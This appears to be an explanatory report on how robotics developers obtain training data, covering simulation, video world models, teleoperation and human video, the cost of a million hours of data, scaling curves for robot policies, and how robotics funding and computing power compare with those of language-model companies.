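AI coding agents did most of the human work that each new simulated task normally requires. One agent used one short recording of the robot in the real scene to rebuild the scene in simulation and write a program that did the task. A separate agent wrote a test that was hidden from the first. Setting up a task cost about $26 on average. The first hour of data cost $107 including set-up, and each further hour cost $81. The method works only for tasks that the simulator can reproduce.

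### Video-generating world models

A world model predicts what will happen next from what a robot sees and does. A physics engine does this with equations, while a video-generating model learns to do it from recordings. In a method called DreamGen, researchers adapt a video generator to footage of their robot. They then give it a picture and an instruction, and it produces a video of the robot doing the task. A second network infers which movements would lead from each frame to the next, and the researchers train a policy on the videos and these movements. A humanoid learned 22 new behaviours this way, although the only teleoperated recordings were of one pick-and-place task.

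A video generator needs no hand-written rules for cloth or liquids. But it has no explicit value for friction or weight that an engineer could correct, and its errors are hard to trace. Its training data usually includes few failures, so it tends to predict that actions will succeed, and a policy trained on its videos may learn the same bias.

Developers rarely publish the cost of this kind of data. The nearest figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used video generation only to redraw simulated movements. The cost of generated video depends heavily on who runs the model. They ran their own copy, but at the published price of Seedance, a commercial service, redrawing one recording would have cost $12 to $63, or roughly $4,000 per hour of data.

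### Robots at work

A working robot can record data from its cameras and motors at almost no extra cost. The most useful recordings show the robot failing and a person taking over, because they capture both the mistake and the correction. Davison quotes Pertsch's view that robot data will get much cheaper once robots earn money while they collect it.

If each of the 500 Amazon robots that share one model worked 5,000 hours a year, they would record 2.5 million hours of data a year, more than any collection in the table above. But almost all of it would show warehouse work. Industry already has thousands of robots running around the clock, but Goldberg says companies save little of the data, partly because a welding arm makes the same movement all day.

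Robots can also practise without a customer, but this saves less labour than it seems to, because somebody still has to put objects back, check whether each attempt succeeded and stop the robot from breaking things. On some tasks, a few extra human demonstrations helped more than many hours of unsupervised practice.

### Who is collecting data

In China, government data-collection centres are among the main buyers of humanoids. RoboMIND, a dataset from Beijing's state-backed humanoid innovation centre, has grown from 107,000 recordings on four types of robot to more than 310,000 on six. In spring 2026, a reporter from Understanding AI watched men in China wearing virtual-reality headsets steer humanoids to open fridges, sweep up trash and move pillows.

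Chinese companies also collect their own data. The robot maker Zerith trained its model on 6,000 hours of recordings selected from its own machines, almost as many as Xiaomi used. In the United States, Generalist said in 2025 that it had more than 270,000 hours of real-world handling data, and it has kept collecting.

Companies also collect data in private homes. In May 2026 the start-up Shift offered, for a limited time, to clean any New York apartment for free if its cleaners could wear cameras under the brims of their caps. It planned to sell the footage to robotics companies. The offer may have been partly a publicity stunt. Pei cites press reports of another programme that has used gloves to record about ten million short episodes in people's homes.

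Open robot datasets are much smaller. *UniWAM* (2026) combined seven open robot sources and got fewer than 5,000 hours, about a third of them simulated. Ma and colleagues released an open collection of 50,000 hours of human video. Academic groups can therefore study learning from human video at a scale that approaches the companies', but not learning from robot data.

### What a million hours would cost

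The table compares the price of a million hours from each source. It is illustrative, and some of the prices are assumptions.

| Source | Price per hour | Price of a million hours | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation in North America (labour only) | $290 | $290 million | Touch, variety |
| Teleoperation in China | $117 | $117 million | Touch, variety |
| Simulation with redrawn video | $81–107 | $81–107 million | Tasks the simulator cannot reproduce |
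| Handheld grippers (assumed) | $30 | $30 million | Forces, the robot's arm |
| Egocentric video in China | $15–29 | $15–29 million | Forces, robot movements |
| Robots at work (assumed) | $1–11 | $1–11 million | Variety |

The figure for handheld grippers assumes that a collector earns $15 an hour and produces half an hour of usable data per hour worked. The grippers themselves would add less than $1 million if each lasted 2,000 hours. The figure for working robots uses the earlier example of a robot that costs $11 an hour to run and works at a third of human speed. If a worker costs $30 an hour, the robot does $10 of work in an hour, so an hour of data costs $1. If the work is worth nothing, the data costs $11. Simulation without redrawn video has no published price, but at Nvidia's speed a million hours would take the same computers about 70 days.

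A million hours of data is affordable by any of these routes. Xiaomi's mixture of 100,000 handheld hours and 7,200 robot hours would cost about $4 million at these prices. Finding enough people and places may be harder. At 14 minutes of data per person-hour, a million hours of teleoperation would take more than 2,000 people working full-time for a year, and they would need many different homes and workplaces to avoid recording the same few scenes.

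Collecting Goldberg's 876 million hours at the Chinese teleoperation price would cost about $100 billion, more than eight times what venture investors have put into humanoid start-ups in 2026. Using egocentric video instead would cost $13–25 billion.

Paxton thinks a mixture of sources could close the gap much sooner. He divides his 70,000 robot-years among 1,000 robots to get 70 years, then divides by ten because simulation can supply ten hours for every robot hour, and by ten again for human video. That leaves 0.7 years, at a cost of around a billion dollars. Dividing by ten twice assumes that the two sources multiply each other's value. If their hours add up instead, each robot hour comes with 20 others, and the same fleet needs 3.3 years. Paxton admits that simulation and human video might not be able to replace robot data if the hard part of robotics is the physics of contact.

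The cheapest hours of data may be the worst value. Pei reports that in one company's test, a policy trained on 10,000 hours of glove recordings did better than one trained on 2 million hours of web video. If glove data costs about the same as handheld data, those 10,000 hours would cost around $300,000. The web video is free to download, but estimating hand positions in 2 million hours of it would cost just as much if processing cost 15 cents per hour of video.

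## What does more data buy?

The price of an hour of data matters less than what the hour does for a robot, as the comparison between 10,000 hours of glove recordings and 2 million hours of web video suggests. A forecaster therefore needs a curve that relates the amount of data to what robots can do afterwards. Researchers call such a fitted curve a scaling law. It is often a power law, the same form as Wright's law:

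error = a × hours^(−b)

If b is 0.1, ten times as much data removes about a fifth of the error. If b is 0.3, it removes half. Many robot studies instead fit a log-linear curve, in which each tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points:

success = a + b × log10(hours)

Scaling laws became a forecasting tool because of language models. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting the next word fell smoothly as they increased its data, size and computing power. A developer could train a few small models, extend the trend and estimate how good a large one would be before paying for it. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power. The method worked well partly because the finished product also works by predicting the next word.

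The link between prediction error and performance is looser for robots. A policy that learns from recordings predicts the movement a person made, and its prediction error is the gap between the two. On a real robot, each movement also changes what the cameras see next, so small errors can lead to situations that no recording contains. A policy may also go around a cup on the left where the person went around it on the right, which raises its error although the movement works. Researchers therefore also count completed tasks in simulation or on physical robots. Prediction error, success in simulation and success on physical robots can give quite different pictures of progress.

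### Prediction error

Prediction error is the easiest measure to obtain because it needs only recordings that the developers kept out of training. Generalist used it in November 2025 for GEN-0, a model it trained on its 270,000 hours of handling data. The model predicted movements in later tasks more accurately when Generalist trained it on more of the data. Two later studies found similar curves for first-person video. According to Ma and colleagues, the HumanScale researchers found that error on real robot recordings fell log-linearly with hours of human video, and Dyna extended a curve of this kind to a million hours.

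*UniWAM* gives the fitted formula for a mixture of robot and human data, where the error is the average squared gap between predicted and recorded movements:

error = 0.03205 − 0.00302 × ln(hours)

The curve fits the measurements very closely, but it reaches zero at about 41,000 hours and becomes negative after that, which is impossible for a squared gap. The largest training run used about 10,000 hours, so the fit must fail by the time training data has grown about fourfold.

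Xiaomi's researchers trained a network with 5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers. With 2,500 and 5,000 hours, the error on unseen recordings fell at first and then rose, because the network had too little data and began to memorise its training examples. With 10,000 and 20,000 hours, the error kept falling.

Researchers disagree about whether lower error makes a better robot. In both *UniWAM* and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, policies with lower error also completed more tasks. But Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Curse of Precision* that error did not reliably predict success at tasks such as pushing a peg into a hole. The type of task may explain the difference. Averaging error over a whole movement can hide errors in the last few millimetres, which hardly matter for tidying a sofa but determine whether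 a peg goes in.

### Success in simulation

Simulators are best for controlled comparisons because they can run thousands of attempts under identical conditions. Ma and colleagues used RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. They pretrained copies of the same model on different amounts of first-person human video, then adapted each copy with 50 robot demonstrations per task. Each copy attempted every task 50 times in each of three settings.

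In the setting where the demonstrations took place, success rose from 71.2% with 100 hours of human video to 80.0% with 10,000 hours. A model without human video reached 69.5%. With new backgrounds and table surfaces, success rose from 25.2% to 58.1%. When clutter, lighting and table height changed too, it rose by about 10 points for every tenfold increase in video. More data therefore helped much more with transfer to new settings than with repeating a task in a familiar one.

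How the model uses its data can matter more than the amount. A second version of the model generated a short video of what should happen next before choosing its movements, and it expressed those movements in a different format. In the familiar setting, its success rate was 87.9% without any human video and stayed between 87.4% and 89.0% with up to 50,000 hours of it. On the first version's curve, reaching 87.9% would have taken about 600,000 hours. But human video still helped the second version in changed surroundings. Its success rate with new backgrounds rose from 49.1% with 100 hours to 73.2% with 50,000 hours.

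*UniWAM* used the same benchmark in its hardest setting. Average task completion rose from 0.35 with 250 hours of robot data to 0.67 with about 5,000, and the curve had not flattened. Adding a matching amount of human video made the policy worse below 1,000 hours and better above that, with a gain of about five points on the full data set. The paper's explanation is that with little data, the differences between human hands and robot grippers hinder the model, while a large data set contains enough examples for it to learn what the two have in common.

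The 1,000-hour threshold probably depends on the method. Ma and colleagues pretrained models on either human video or robot recordings, so no model had to reconcile the two during pretraining. Human video did better from 500 hours upwards, and 1,000 hours of it beat 5,000 hours of robot recordings in all three settings. Robot recordings had a small advantage in changed surroundings only at 100 hours.

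Preparing data better can also substitute for collecting more. Human video comes from many sources that describe hand positions in different coordinate systems. Converting 1,000 hours of it to a single system raised success with new backgrounds from 43.2% to 52.2%. At the rate in the first curve, the same gain would take nearly four times as much video. In a later experiment, adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised success in the hardest setting from 70.8% to 74.4%. Varying the colours and lighting of the training images, together with other changes to the final stage of training, then raised it to 84.6%.

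### Success on physical robots

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* contains the clearest curve of performance against data from real robots. The models were pretrained on different amounts of handheld data, then all adapted in the same way with robot data. The test tasks were storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa, in places and with objects absent from training.

| Hours of handheld data | Success in new places |
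|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours added 27 points, and the next 17,500 added 22. Storing shoes improved the most, from 0% to 75%. A larger network also helped. With 20,000 hours of data, a network with 2.6 billion parameters succeeded in 61% of attempts, and one with 10.5 billion succeeded in 79%.

Other tests with a similar amount of data look much less impressive. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, meaning one built on a vision-language model, on between 3,000 and 20,000 hours of teleoperated recordings from nine kinds of two-armed robot. They then adapted it to 25 tabletop tasks, using up to 130 demonstrations of each, and tested it on those tasks. Success rose consistently with more data and did not level off, and the trend was similar on three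 different robots.

But over the benchmark's full 100 tasks, the best model averaged only about 17% success and completed 35% of the steps. On many tasks it failed in all 15 attempts. Xiaomi's 75% and this 17% both come from policies pretrained on about 20,000 hours of data, so the choice of tasks can affect the success rate more than anything a scaling curve measures. A rising curve also does not mean that the robot is close to being useful.

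Another test is whether a robot can do tasks it has not trained for. Ma and colleagues gave a wheeled robot 20 such tasks, with a picture of the desired result for each. A model trained on 14,600 hours of robot data alone succeeded in 20.0% of attempts. Adding 15,900 hours of human video raised this to 26.0%, and adding 45,900 hours raised it to 30.5%. The number of tasks the robot completed at least once grew from 10 to 16. It never managed to plug a cable into a power strip or to open a drawer and put something inside.

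Ten attempts per task is too few to trust any single result. The robot lifted a block in eight of ten attempts with no human video and in three of ten with the most human video. If a robot succeeds in five of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 24% to 76%. The averages over 200 attempts are more reliable, but a difference of four or five percentage points may still be chance.

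The table gives the main results for each study. The last column divides the total gain by the number of tenfold increases in data.

| Study | Data varied | Where the robot worked | Success | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 100 to 10,000 hours of human video | Simulation, familiar setting | 71.2% to 80.0% | 4 |
| Ma and colleagues | 100 to 10,000 hours of human video | Simulation, new backgrounds | 25.2% to 58.1% | 16 |
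| *UniWAM* | 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data | Simulation, everything changed | 35% to 67% | 25 |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | 2,500 to 20,000 hours from handheld grippers | Physical robots, new places | 53% to 75% | 24 |

### Variety beats repetition

Hours are a crude measure of training data because a robot learns more from an hour in a new kitchen than from another hour in the same one. Xu and colleagues call a 2024 study by Lin and others the most systematic evidence for this. In that study, a policy's ability to handle new places and objects improved as a power law in the number of different places and objects in its training data. Adding demonstrations in the same place helped far less.

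Ma and colleagues tested the same idea on human video. They built two series of training sets that both ended with the same 5,000 hours, covering 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes. In one series, even the smallest set, of 100 hours, briefly covered every task and scene. In the other, the smallest set covered only 62 tasks and 222 scenes, and the larger sets added more of both.

The series with growing variety had the steeper curve, by almost five points per tenfold increase in data when the backgrounds changed. Both series end at the same point, so the steeper one starts lower. Over the 50-fold range, the difference in slope implies that 100 varied hours did about eight points better than 100 narrow ones. Developers who want transfer should therefore spread their early hours over as many tasks and places as they can.

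More hours of robot data can stop helping when the scenes lack variety. In the hardest simulated setting, success after adaptation was 71.0% with 8,475 hours of robot data and 70.8% with 14,618. The researchers attribute this to the limited range of scenes in teleoperated recordings. Adding human video, which has more varied scenes, raised success again. This supports Paxton's objection to relying on data from working robots.

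### Fine tolerances

Variety helps a robot cope with new places, but some tasks are hard even in a place that never changes. Xu and colleagues studied this by training a simulated robot arm on scripted demonstrations to put a square peg into a square hole. They varied the number of demonstrations and the gap between peg and hole, from 10 millimetres to 4.

The failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations at every gap size, but the exponent b shrank from 0.72 at 10 millimetres to 0.19 at 4. Halving the failures therefore takes about 2.6 times as many demonstrations with the 10-millimetre gap and about 38 times as many with the 4-millimetre gap. Stacking narrow blocks and rolling a ball to a target showed the same pattern.

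They then fitted a formula for the number of demonstrations N that a robot needs to reach a given success rate with a gap of P millimetres:

log(N) = m ÷ (P − c) + n

Here m and n are fitted constants, and c is the smallest gap the system can handle. As P approaches c, the number of demonstrations needed grows faster than exponentially. For the peg, c was 2.35 millimetres, so if the formula holds, no amount of data would let the robot handle a smaller gap.

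Better equipment and better demonstrations lowered the limit. It rose to 3.85 millimetres without a wrist camera, and fell to 1.27 millimetres when the demonstrator pushed the peg straight in instead of pausing to realign it. The direct approach failed about half the time, but the researchers kept only the successes, which gave the policy a clearer example to follow. A developer stuck on a precise task may therefore gain more from a camera or cleaner recordings than from ten times as much data.

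This is good evidence that high precision takes a lot of data, but the exact formula is less certain. The researchers fitted three constants to only five or six gap sizes per task, and estimated some of the values of N by extending their own power laws. They did not use physical robots, and their policies learned only by imitation. Trial-and-error learning might refine a movement after imitation has reached its limit. Many real connectors leave a gap well under a millimetre, and engineers usually handle those with force control and accurate models of the parts, which need no training data.

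### Extending the curves

The following calculation illustrates how much data a reliable robot might need. It extends the two results from the simulated familiar setting, 71.2% success at 100 hours and 80.0% at 10,000, in two ways. One assumes that success keeps rising by 4.4 points for every tenfold increase in data. The other assumes that the failure rate, which fell from 28.8% to 20.0%, keeps shrinking as a power law with b equal to 0.079.

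| Target success | Hours needed if success rises log-linearly | Hours needed if failures follow a power law |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 140,000 | 380,000 |
| 90% | 1.9 million | 63 million |
| 95% | 26 million | 400 billion |
| 99% | 210 million | 270 billion billion |

The two estimates for 90% are about 2 million and 60 million hours, a thirtyfold difference. At the Chinese price for first-person video, the smaller amount would cost $28–54 million and the larger $1–1.8 billion.

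Under the log-linear curve, a tenfold increase in data always lowers the failure rate by 4.4 percentage points. Under the power law, it removes about 17% of the remaining failures, which is 3.3 points when the robot fails 20% of the time and 1.7 points when it fails 10% of the time.

The measured success rates are not precise enough to show which curve is right. At 1,000 hours, the log-linear curve gives 75.6% and the power law 76.0%. Each measured rate comes from 2,500 attempts, so its margin of error is about 1.6 points, four times the gap between the curves. Even assuming the log-linear curve, a small error in the measurements would greatly change the estimate of how much data is needed to reach 90%. That estimate would be 6.6 million hours if the true success rate at 10,000 hours were 79%, and 0.7 million hours if it were 81%.

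The power law is the safer guide at high success rates because it never predicts a failure rate below zero. The log-linear curve passes 100% at about 350 million hours, so it must be wrong at some point before then. Going from 90% to 99% is far harder than going from 80% to 90%, because the robot has to eliminate nine-tenths of its remaining failures instead of half. Under this power law, reaching 99% would take 270 billion billion hours of data, more than everyone alive would live through in three million years. This figure is an extrapolation rather than a forecast, and it implies that nobody would reach 99% by adding more of the same data to the same method.

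Xiaomi's real-robot results give very different numbers. Success rose from 53% with 2,500 hours of data to 75% with 20,000. Extending that trend gives 90% success at about 80,000 hours with the log-linear curve and 410,000 with the power law. Some company collections of human recordings are already that large. Reaching 99% would take about 800 million hours under the power law, which is coincidentally close to Goldberg's 100,000 years. Xiaomi's curve is steeper because its robots worked in new places, where more data helps most. The curve would probably flatten as success in new places approached the rate in familiar ones.

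High reliability is also hard to measure. To estimate a failure rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point, a tester needs roughly 1,500 attempts at each task, but real-robot studies typically include only 10 to 15.

### What the curves leave out

Most of these curves measure tasks that last from seconds to a few minutes, so they are a poor guide to longer jobs. On the simulated benchmark RoboDojo, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* succeeded in 24% of tasks with many steps, its highest rate among the benchmark's five groups of tasks, and 7% of tasks that require remembering something the robot saw earlier. Xiaomi also showed a robot packing a suitcase for more than ten minutes, but one video doesn't show how often the robot succeeds. Nobody has published a curve that relates hours of data to hours of unattended work.

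The curves also mainly measure performance on known tasks in new places. On a simulated kitchen benchmark, Xiaomi's model completed 80% of single skills, 57% of the combinations it had trained on and 32% of new combinations, up from a previous best of 15% on the new combinations. On RoboDojo's open-ended instructions for tasks outside the training set, it scored under 4%. A general-purpose robot has to do new kinds of task, and there is little evidence on how data helps with those. The comparison on 20 untrained tasks, with its gain from 20.0% to 30.5%, is one of the few on physical robots.

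Every curve here describes learning from recordings. Robots that learn from their own failures might improve much faster per hour, because their data would cover exactly what they get wrong. Language models improved a great deal through trial-and-error training after their developers had used much of the available text. If robots can do the same, a forecast based on imitation alone would be too pessimistic. It could also be too optimistic if practice on physical machines proves slow and expensive.

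Most of the largest studies come from companies that develop the models they measure, including Generalist, Dyna, Xiaomi and Robbyant, which built the model that Wu and colleagues tested. A curve that is still rising helps a company raise money, and companies have little reason to publish one that has flattened. Ma and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, have released their data, code and models so that others can repeat the work. They also note that some groups found small or inconsistent gains from human video.

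Computing power also grows along these curves. Xiaomi had more than 100,000 hours of data but stopped its comparison at 20,000 because of its computing budget. Ma and colleagues processed 16 times as many examples per training step for their largest collection as for their smallest, so some of the gain they measured may come from extra computing power rather than extra data.

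## Has robotics been short of money or computing power?

Xiaomi stopped its scaling comparison at 20,000 hours of data because it lacked the computing budget to continue, although it already had five times as much data. Money limited that project, but it is harder to say whether the whole field has been short of it, partly because published funding totals cover very different sets of companies.

### What investors have put in

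The venture capital firm F-Prime publishes one of the most widely quoted series on robotics funding. Its *State of Robotics 2021-2025* covers companies in the Americas, Europe and Israel, and counts driverless cars, drones, surgical robots and sensor makers as robotics. Its general-purpose category covers companies that use generative AI to build humanoids or robot foundation models. *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) reports a later F-Prime update, which raised the 2025 total and projected the total for 2026. Investors had already supplied $50.7 billion by the end of September.

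| Year | All robotics ($ billion) | Driverless cars | General-purpose robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18.9 | about 10 | 0.1 |
| 2022 | 13.0 | about 4 | 0.2 |
| 2023 | 8.5 | about 2 | 0.3 |
| 2024 | 19.9 | about 8 | 2.0 |
| 2025 | 20.4, later revised to 22.1 | about 1 | 6.1 |
| 2026 (projected) | 60.7 | at least 16 | at least 5 |

Driverless cars distort the trend in robotics funding. A single $5.6 billion round for Waymo made up 28% of the 2024 total, and Waymo's $16 billion round in early 2026 is nearly a third of the money raised by September. On F-Prime's first count, robotics funding grew by only 3% in 2025, but by 70% excluding driverless cars.

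General-purpose robotics raised $8.7 billion in the five years to 2025, 93% of it in the last two. The $5 billion that Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported for 2025 was an early projection, which F-Prime's *State of Robotics H1 2025* (2025) made by extending data from the first eight months to the full year.

The table gives only a minimum for 2026. Faisal lists seven rounds for humanoid and foundation-model companies totaling $4.9 billion, including $1.4 billion each for NEURA Robotics and Skild AI, $1 billion for Physical Intelligence and $700 million for FieldAI. Generalist raised another $400 million in June. Dealroom's figure of nearly $12 billion for humanoid start-ups is probably closer to the true total, though Dealroom may define the group differently.

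Humanoid makers raised roughly $3 billion in 2025, up from $1.4 billion in 2024, according to State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids*. Figure received more than $1 billion of the 2025 total. If this count is comparable with F-Prime's, about half of the $6.1 billion for general-purpose robotics went to companies that mainly make software.

### Why the totals disagree

Other trackers' totals for 2025 range from about half of F-Prime's to more than one and a half times as much.

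| Tracker | 2025 total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase | $10.4 billion by early November | Start-ups worldwide, rounds of at least $200,000 |
| F-Prime | $20.4 billion, later $22.1 billion | Americas, Europe and Israel, with driverless cars |
| PitchBook | $27.6 billion | Worldwide, 1,009 deals, no separate category for driverless cars |
| Andra Keay | about $35 billion | A broad monthly list of rounds |

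The Crunchbase figure comes from A3's *Early Roomba lore, robotics funding rises, and Waymo invades more cities*, and the PitchBook figure comes from Javaheri's *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* (2026). PitchBook, a data firm, includes China, where the humanoid makers Galbot and Robotera together raised $440 million in the last quarter of 2025. Keay (2026), who writes a newsletter on robot start-ups, uses a broader definition still, which includes robotics companies in biotechnology. She found 127 rounds in December 2025 alone, while PitchBook's count averaged 83 a month that quarter.

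The trackers do roughly agree on defence's share of investment, which was 31% ($6.3 billion) of F-Prime's 2025 total and 29% ($8 billion) of PitchBook's. Most of that money went to drones. Robotics and Automation News gives 63%, but that matches F-Prime's projection for all "vertical" robotics, meaning robots for particular industries, including defence.

The money is also concentrated in a few companies. In 2025, 29 rounds of more than $150 million supplied two-thirds of F-Prime's total. Rounds of $2.5 million to $15 million have totaled $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion every year since 2021, so the boom has hardly reached young companies.

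Investment totals for 2026 differ as much as those for 2025. Hannover Messe's *Robotics Is Rolling in Money* (2026) reports a Dealroom total of $55.8 billion by early June, more than F-Prime had recorded by the end of September. Prosus Ventures (2026), an investor in the field, counted $55 billion by August and expected $89 billion by December. All of these totals show a record year, but none measures spending on general-purpose robots.

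### Corporate and state money

Venture totals leave out what large companies spend on their own robots. Tesla is converting production lines at its Fremont factory to make its Optimus humanoid and wants to build a million a year. Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Amazon all develop robot models in-house. These companies rarely publish a robotics budget, so total spending exceeds the venture totals by an unknown amount. The venture totals do include corporate investments in start-ups, such as those Amazon, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Bosch and Schaeffler made in NEURA's funding round.

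China's government is the largest public backer of humanoids. Reuters reported in May 2025 that it had allocated more than $20 billion to the sector within a year and was setting up a one-trillion-yuan fund (about $137 billion) for start-ups in fields such as AI and robotics. Officials will spend these commitments over many years, and the fund will be spread across many technologies. State purchases of humanoids and related technology were far smaller, at 214 million yuan (about $30 million) in 2024, up from 4.7 million yuan in 2023, according to Reuters.

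The United States funds robotics mainly through the military. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, according to IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World*. That is more than twice what F-Prime's investors put into general-purpose robotics in 2025, but developing drones that find targets does not teach robots household tasks such as folding laundry.

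### The comparison with language models

In the third quarter of 2026, robotics start-ups worldwide raised $9.9 billion, according to Crunchbase figures in Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics*. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same quarter.

The two figures measure different things. A start-up spends the money it raises over several years, on salaries, factories, robots and data as well as computing. Anthropic's figure is one kind of expense in one quarter, and customers covered much of it. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for those three months. Physical Intelligence and Skild earn little or nothing.

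Even so, leading AI companies spend far more on computing than robotics start-ups raise. Anthropic spent more on computing in that quarter than F-Prime's general-purpose companies raised in total from 2021 to 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. That is roughly four times what humanoid start-ups have raised this year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the large cloud companies' capital spending at nearly $700 billion for the year.

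The gap used to be much smaller. In 2023, the year it released Claude 2, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing, while general-purpose robotics companies raised about $300 million. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence raised $600 million in a single round, more than Anthropic's computing bill for 2023. Leading robotics companies now have budgets about the size of a language-model company's three years ago, although they also have to buy robots and pay people to record data.

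Anthropic's spending grew as customers paid for its models. If robots had earned money at the same rate, investors would presumably have funded more of them. The present gap in spending is therefore weak evidence about whether a shortage of money caused robotics to lag.

### Computing power

Epoch AI compared the computing power used to train robot manipulation models with that used to train the largest AI models of any kind. It collected 26 manipulation models tested on a real robot and fitted a trend line to the 14 that ranked among the five largest when they appeared. In August 2025 that line was at about 1% of the equivalent line for the largest AI models.

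Epoch's totals are generous because most robot policies start from a vision-language model, and Epoch included all the computing that went into that model if its parameters affect what the robot does. For GR00T N1.5, an Nvidia model, training on robot data accounted for only about a sixth of the total. Two systems from 2022 also raise the line because they used Google's large language model PaLM to choose among robot skills. Every manipulation model from 2025 in the data set falls below the line.

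| Model | Training operations | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, xAI's frontier model (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100% |
| Nvidia's Cosmos video model, as Meta adapted it for robots (June 2025) | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.3% |
| GR00T N1.5 (June 2025) | 5.8 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Physical Intelligence's π0.5 (April 2025) | 6.1 × 10²² | 0.01% |

Epoch could not estimate the computing power for most of the robot models it looked at, including Google's Gemini Robotics, which might be among the largest. The figures also omit the computing used for simulations and artificial training data, which can exceed that used for the training itself. The uncertainty in the robot trend alone would allow anything from about 0.3% to 5%.

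Since 2018, computing power has grown at nearly the same rate for robot manipulation models (about 4.5-fold a year) and frontier models (about 5-fold), so robot models have stayed roughly three years behind. In August 2025 they were where frontier models had been in late 2022, around the launch of ChatGPT. That was enough computing power for a useful chatbot, but no comparable robot has appeared.

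Epoch's data end in July 2025, and robot models have grown since. Amazon's model has 62 billion parameters, and Xiaomi's largest has 10.5 billion. According to Activant Capital, an investment firm, Generalist's models improved abruptly once they passed 7 billion parameters, which gives developers a reason to build bigger ones.

A rough calculation suggests that the gap remains. Training a 62-billion-parameter model once on a million hours of video, at the 2,000 tokens a second used earlier, would take about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming about six operations per parameter for each token. If Epoch's frontier trend has continued, the largest models of late 2026 use about 1.9 × 10²⁷, so the robot model would use 0.14% as much. Ten passes through the data would raise that to 1.4%. The calculation uses the largest model and one of the largest collections mentioned so far, but leaves out the computing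 used to train any model the developer started from.

### Why the 1% fits two explanations

Epoch thinks robotics has mainly been short of data. Many of the best manipulation systems come from companies such as Google, which have the chips because they train much larger models for other purposes. If they don't use those chips for robots, more computing power probably wouldn't help yet. Epoch bases its view about data on correspondence with robotics experts and on public comments, not on its compute figures.

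The relative prices of data and computing support this view. For example, one training pass of Xiaomi's 10.5-billion-parameter model over the same million hours would take 4.5 × 10²³ operations, or about 315,000 chip-hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $800,000, whereas a million hours of even the cheapest human video costs $15 million. A company at this stage can put more money into computing only if someone has already spent far more on data.

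A rich company with access to chips can still underinvest in robots. Google can rent a chip to a customer or use it to improve a product that already earns money, and either may pay better than a robot model that might become useful in ten years. Smaller developers may not have the money to invest.

Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) adds another reason for the gap. Small vision-language models already do what robots need from them, so robotics companies gain little by starting from a frontier model. That would keep robot models small even if data and money were plentiful. Humanoid Guide's *Compute Is Destiny* describes a July 2026 panel at which four AI developers, one of them from Field AI, disagreed about whether computing power, model design, energy or data was the limit.

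### Why OpenAI left robotics and came back

OpenAI is one of the few companies with money and chips that had to choose between robots and language. Training its robotic hand to solve a Rubik's cube in 2019 took 8.6 × 10²⁰ operations, by Epoch's estimate. GPT-2, its language model of the same year, took about twice as many. A year later, GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³, about 360 times as many as the hand.

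By then OpenAI was leaving robotics. It decided to stop the research in October 2020, and the decision became public in July 2021, when co-founder Wojciech Zaremba explained it in a podcast interview. He said the company made huge progress wherever it had plenty of data, but a lack of data had held the robotics team back. OpenAI moved the team to other projects, and a spokesperson said learning from human feedback was producing faster progress.

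OpenAI's decision to give up on robotics is good evidence for the data explanation, because its team had both expertise and computing power. The company also moved staff to where progress was fastest, which left robotics with less of everything. It could have paid people to record robot data in 2020, but that would have been slow and expensive, while text was already available.

OpenAI returned to robotics first as an investor, backing 1X in 2023 and Figure and Physical Intelligence in 2024. It also began rebuilding its own robotics team in 2024, and that November hired Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led work on augmented-reality glasses at Meta, to run robotics and consumer hardware. Figure ended its partnership with OpenAI in early 2025 and now runs its own model, Helix, on all its robots. Robot data was still scarce when OpenAI came back, but by then policies could use general knowledge from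 language and vision models, and collecting data had become much cheaper.

### What earlier money bought

Colossus, a publisher of investment research, counts $26 billion of venture funding for American robotics companies over about a decade. It concludes that the money brought many robots out of the laboratory but led to little real progress beyond pilot projects.

The decade's $26 billion in funding is weak evidence against the view that robotics has been short of money, because more than 90% of it went to robots for orderly places such as warehouses, hospitals and hotels. Investors began to back robots for unpredictable places seriously only in 2024, when six young companies received more than a third of the year's robotics funding. Over the decade, investors were therefore mostly testing whether narrow robots could make money, not whether well-funded developers could build general-purpose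 ones.

Hospital delivery robots are a better test, because companies have kept trying for more than 30 years. HelpMate, a robot that carried meals and linen, went into paid pilots in 1991. Its maker had about 100 robots and $4.5 million in revenue when it went public in 1997. A medical supplier bought the company three years later and dropped the robots. At least five other companies have since built similar machines, and none has sold widely. Blocked corridors, crowded lifts and emergencies still cause problems for the robots despite repeated rounds of funding.

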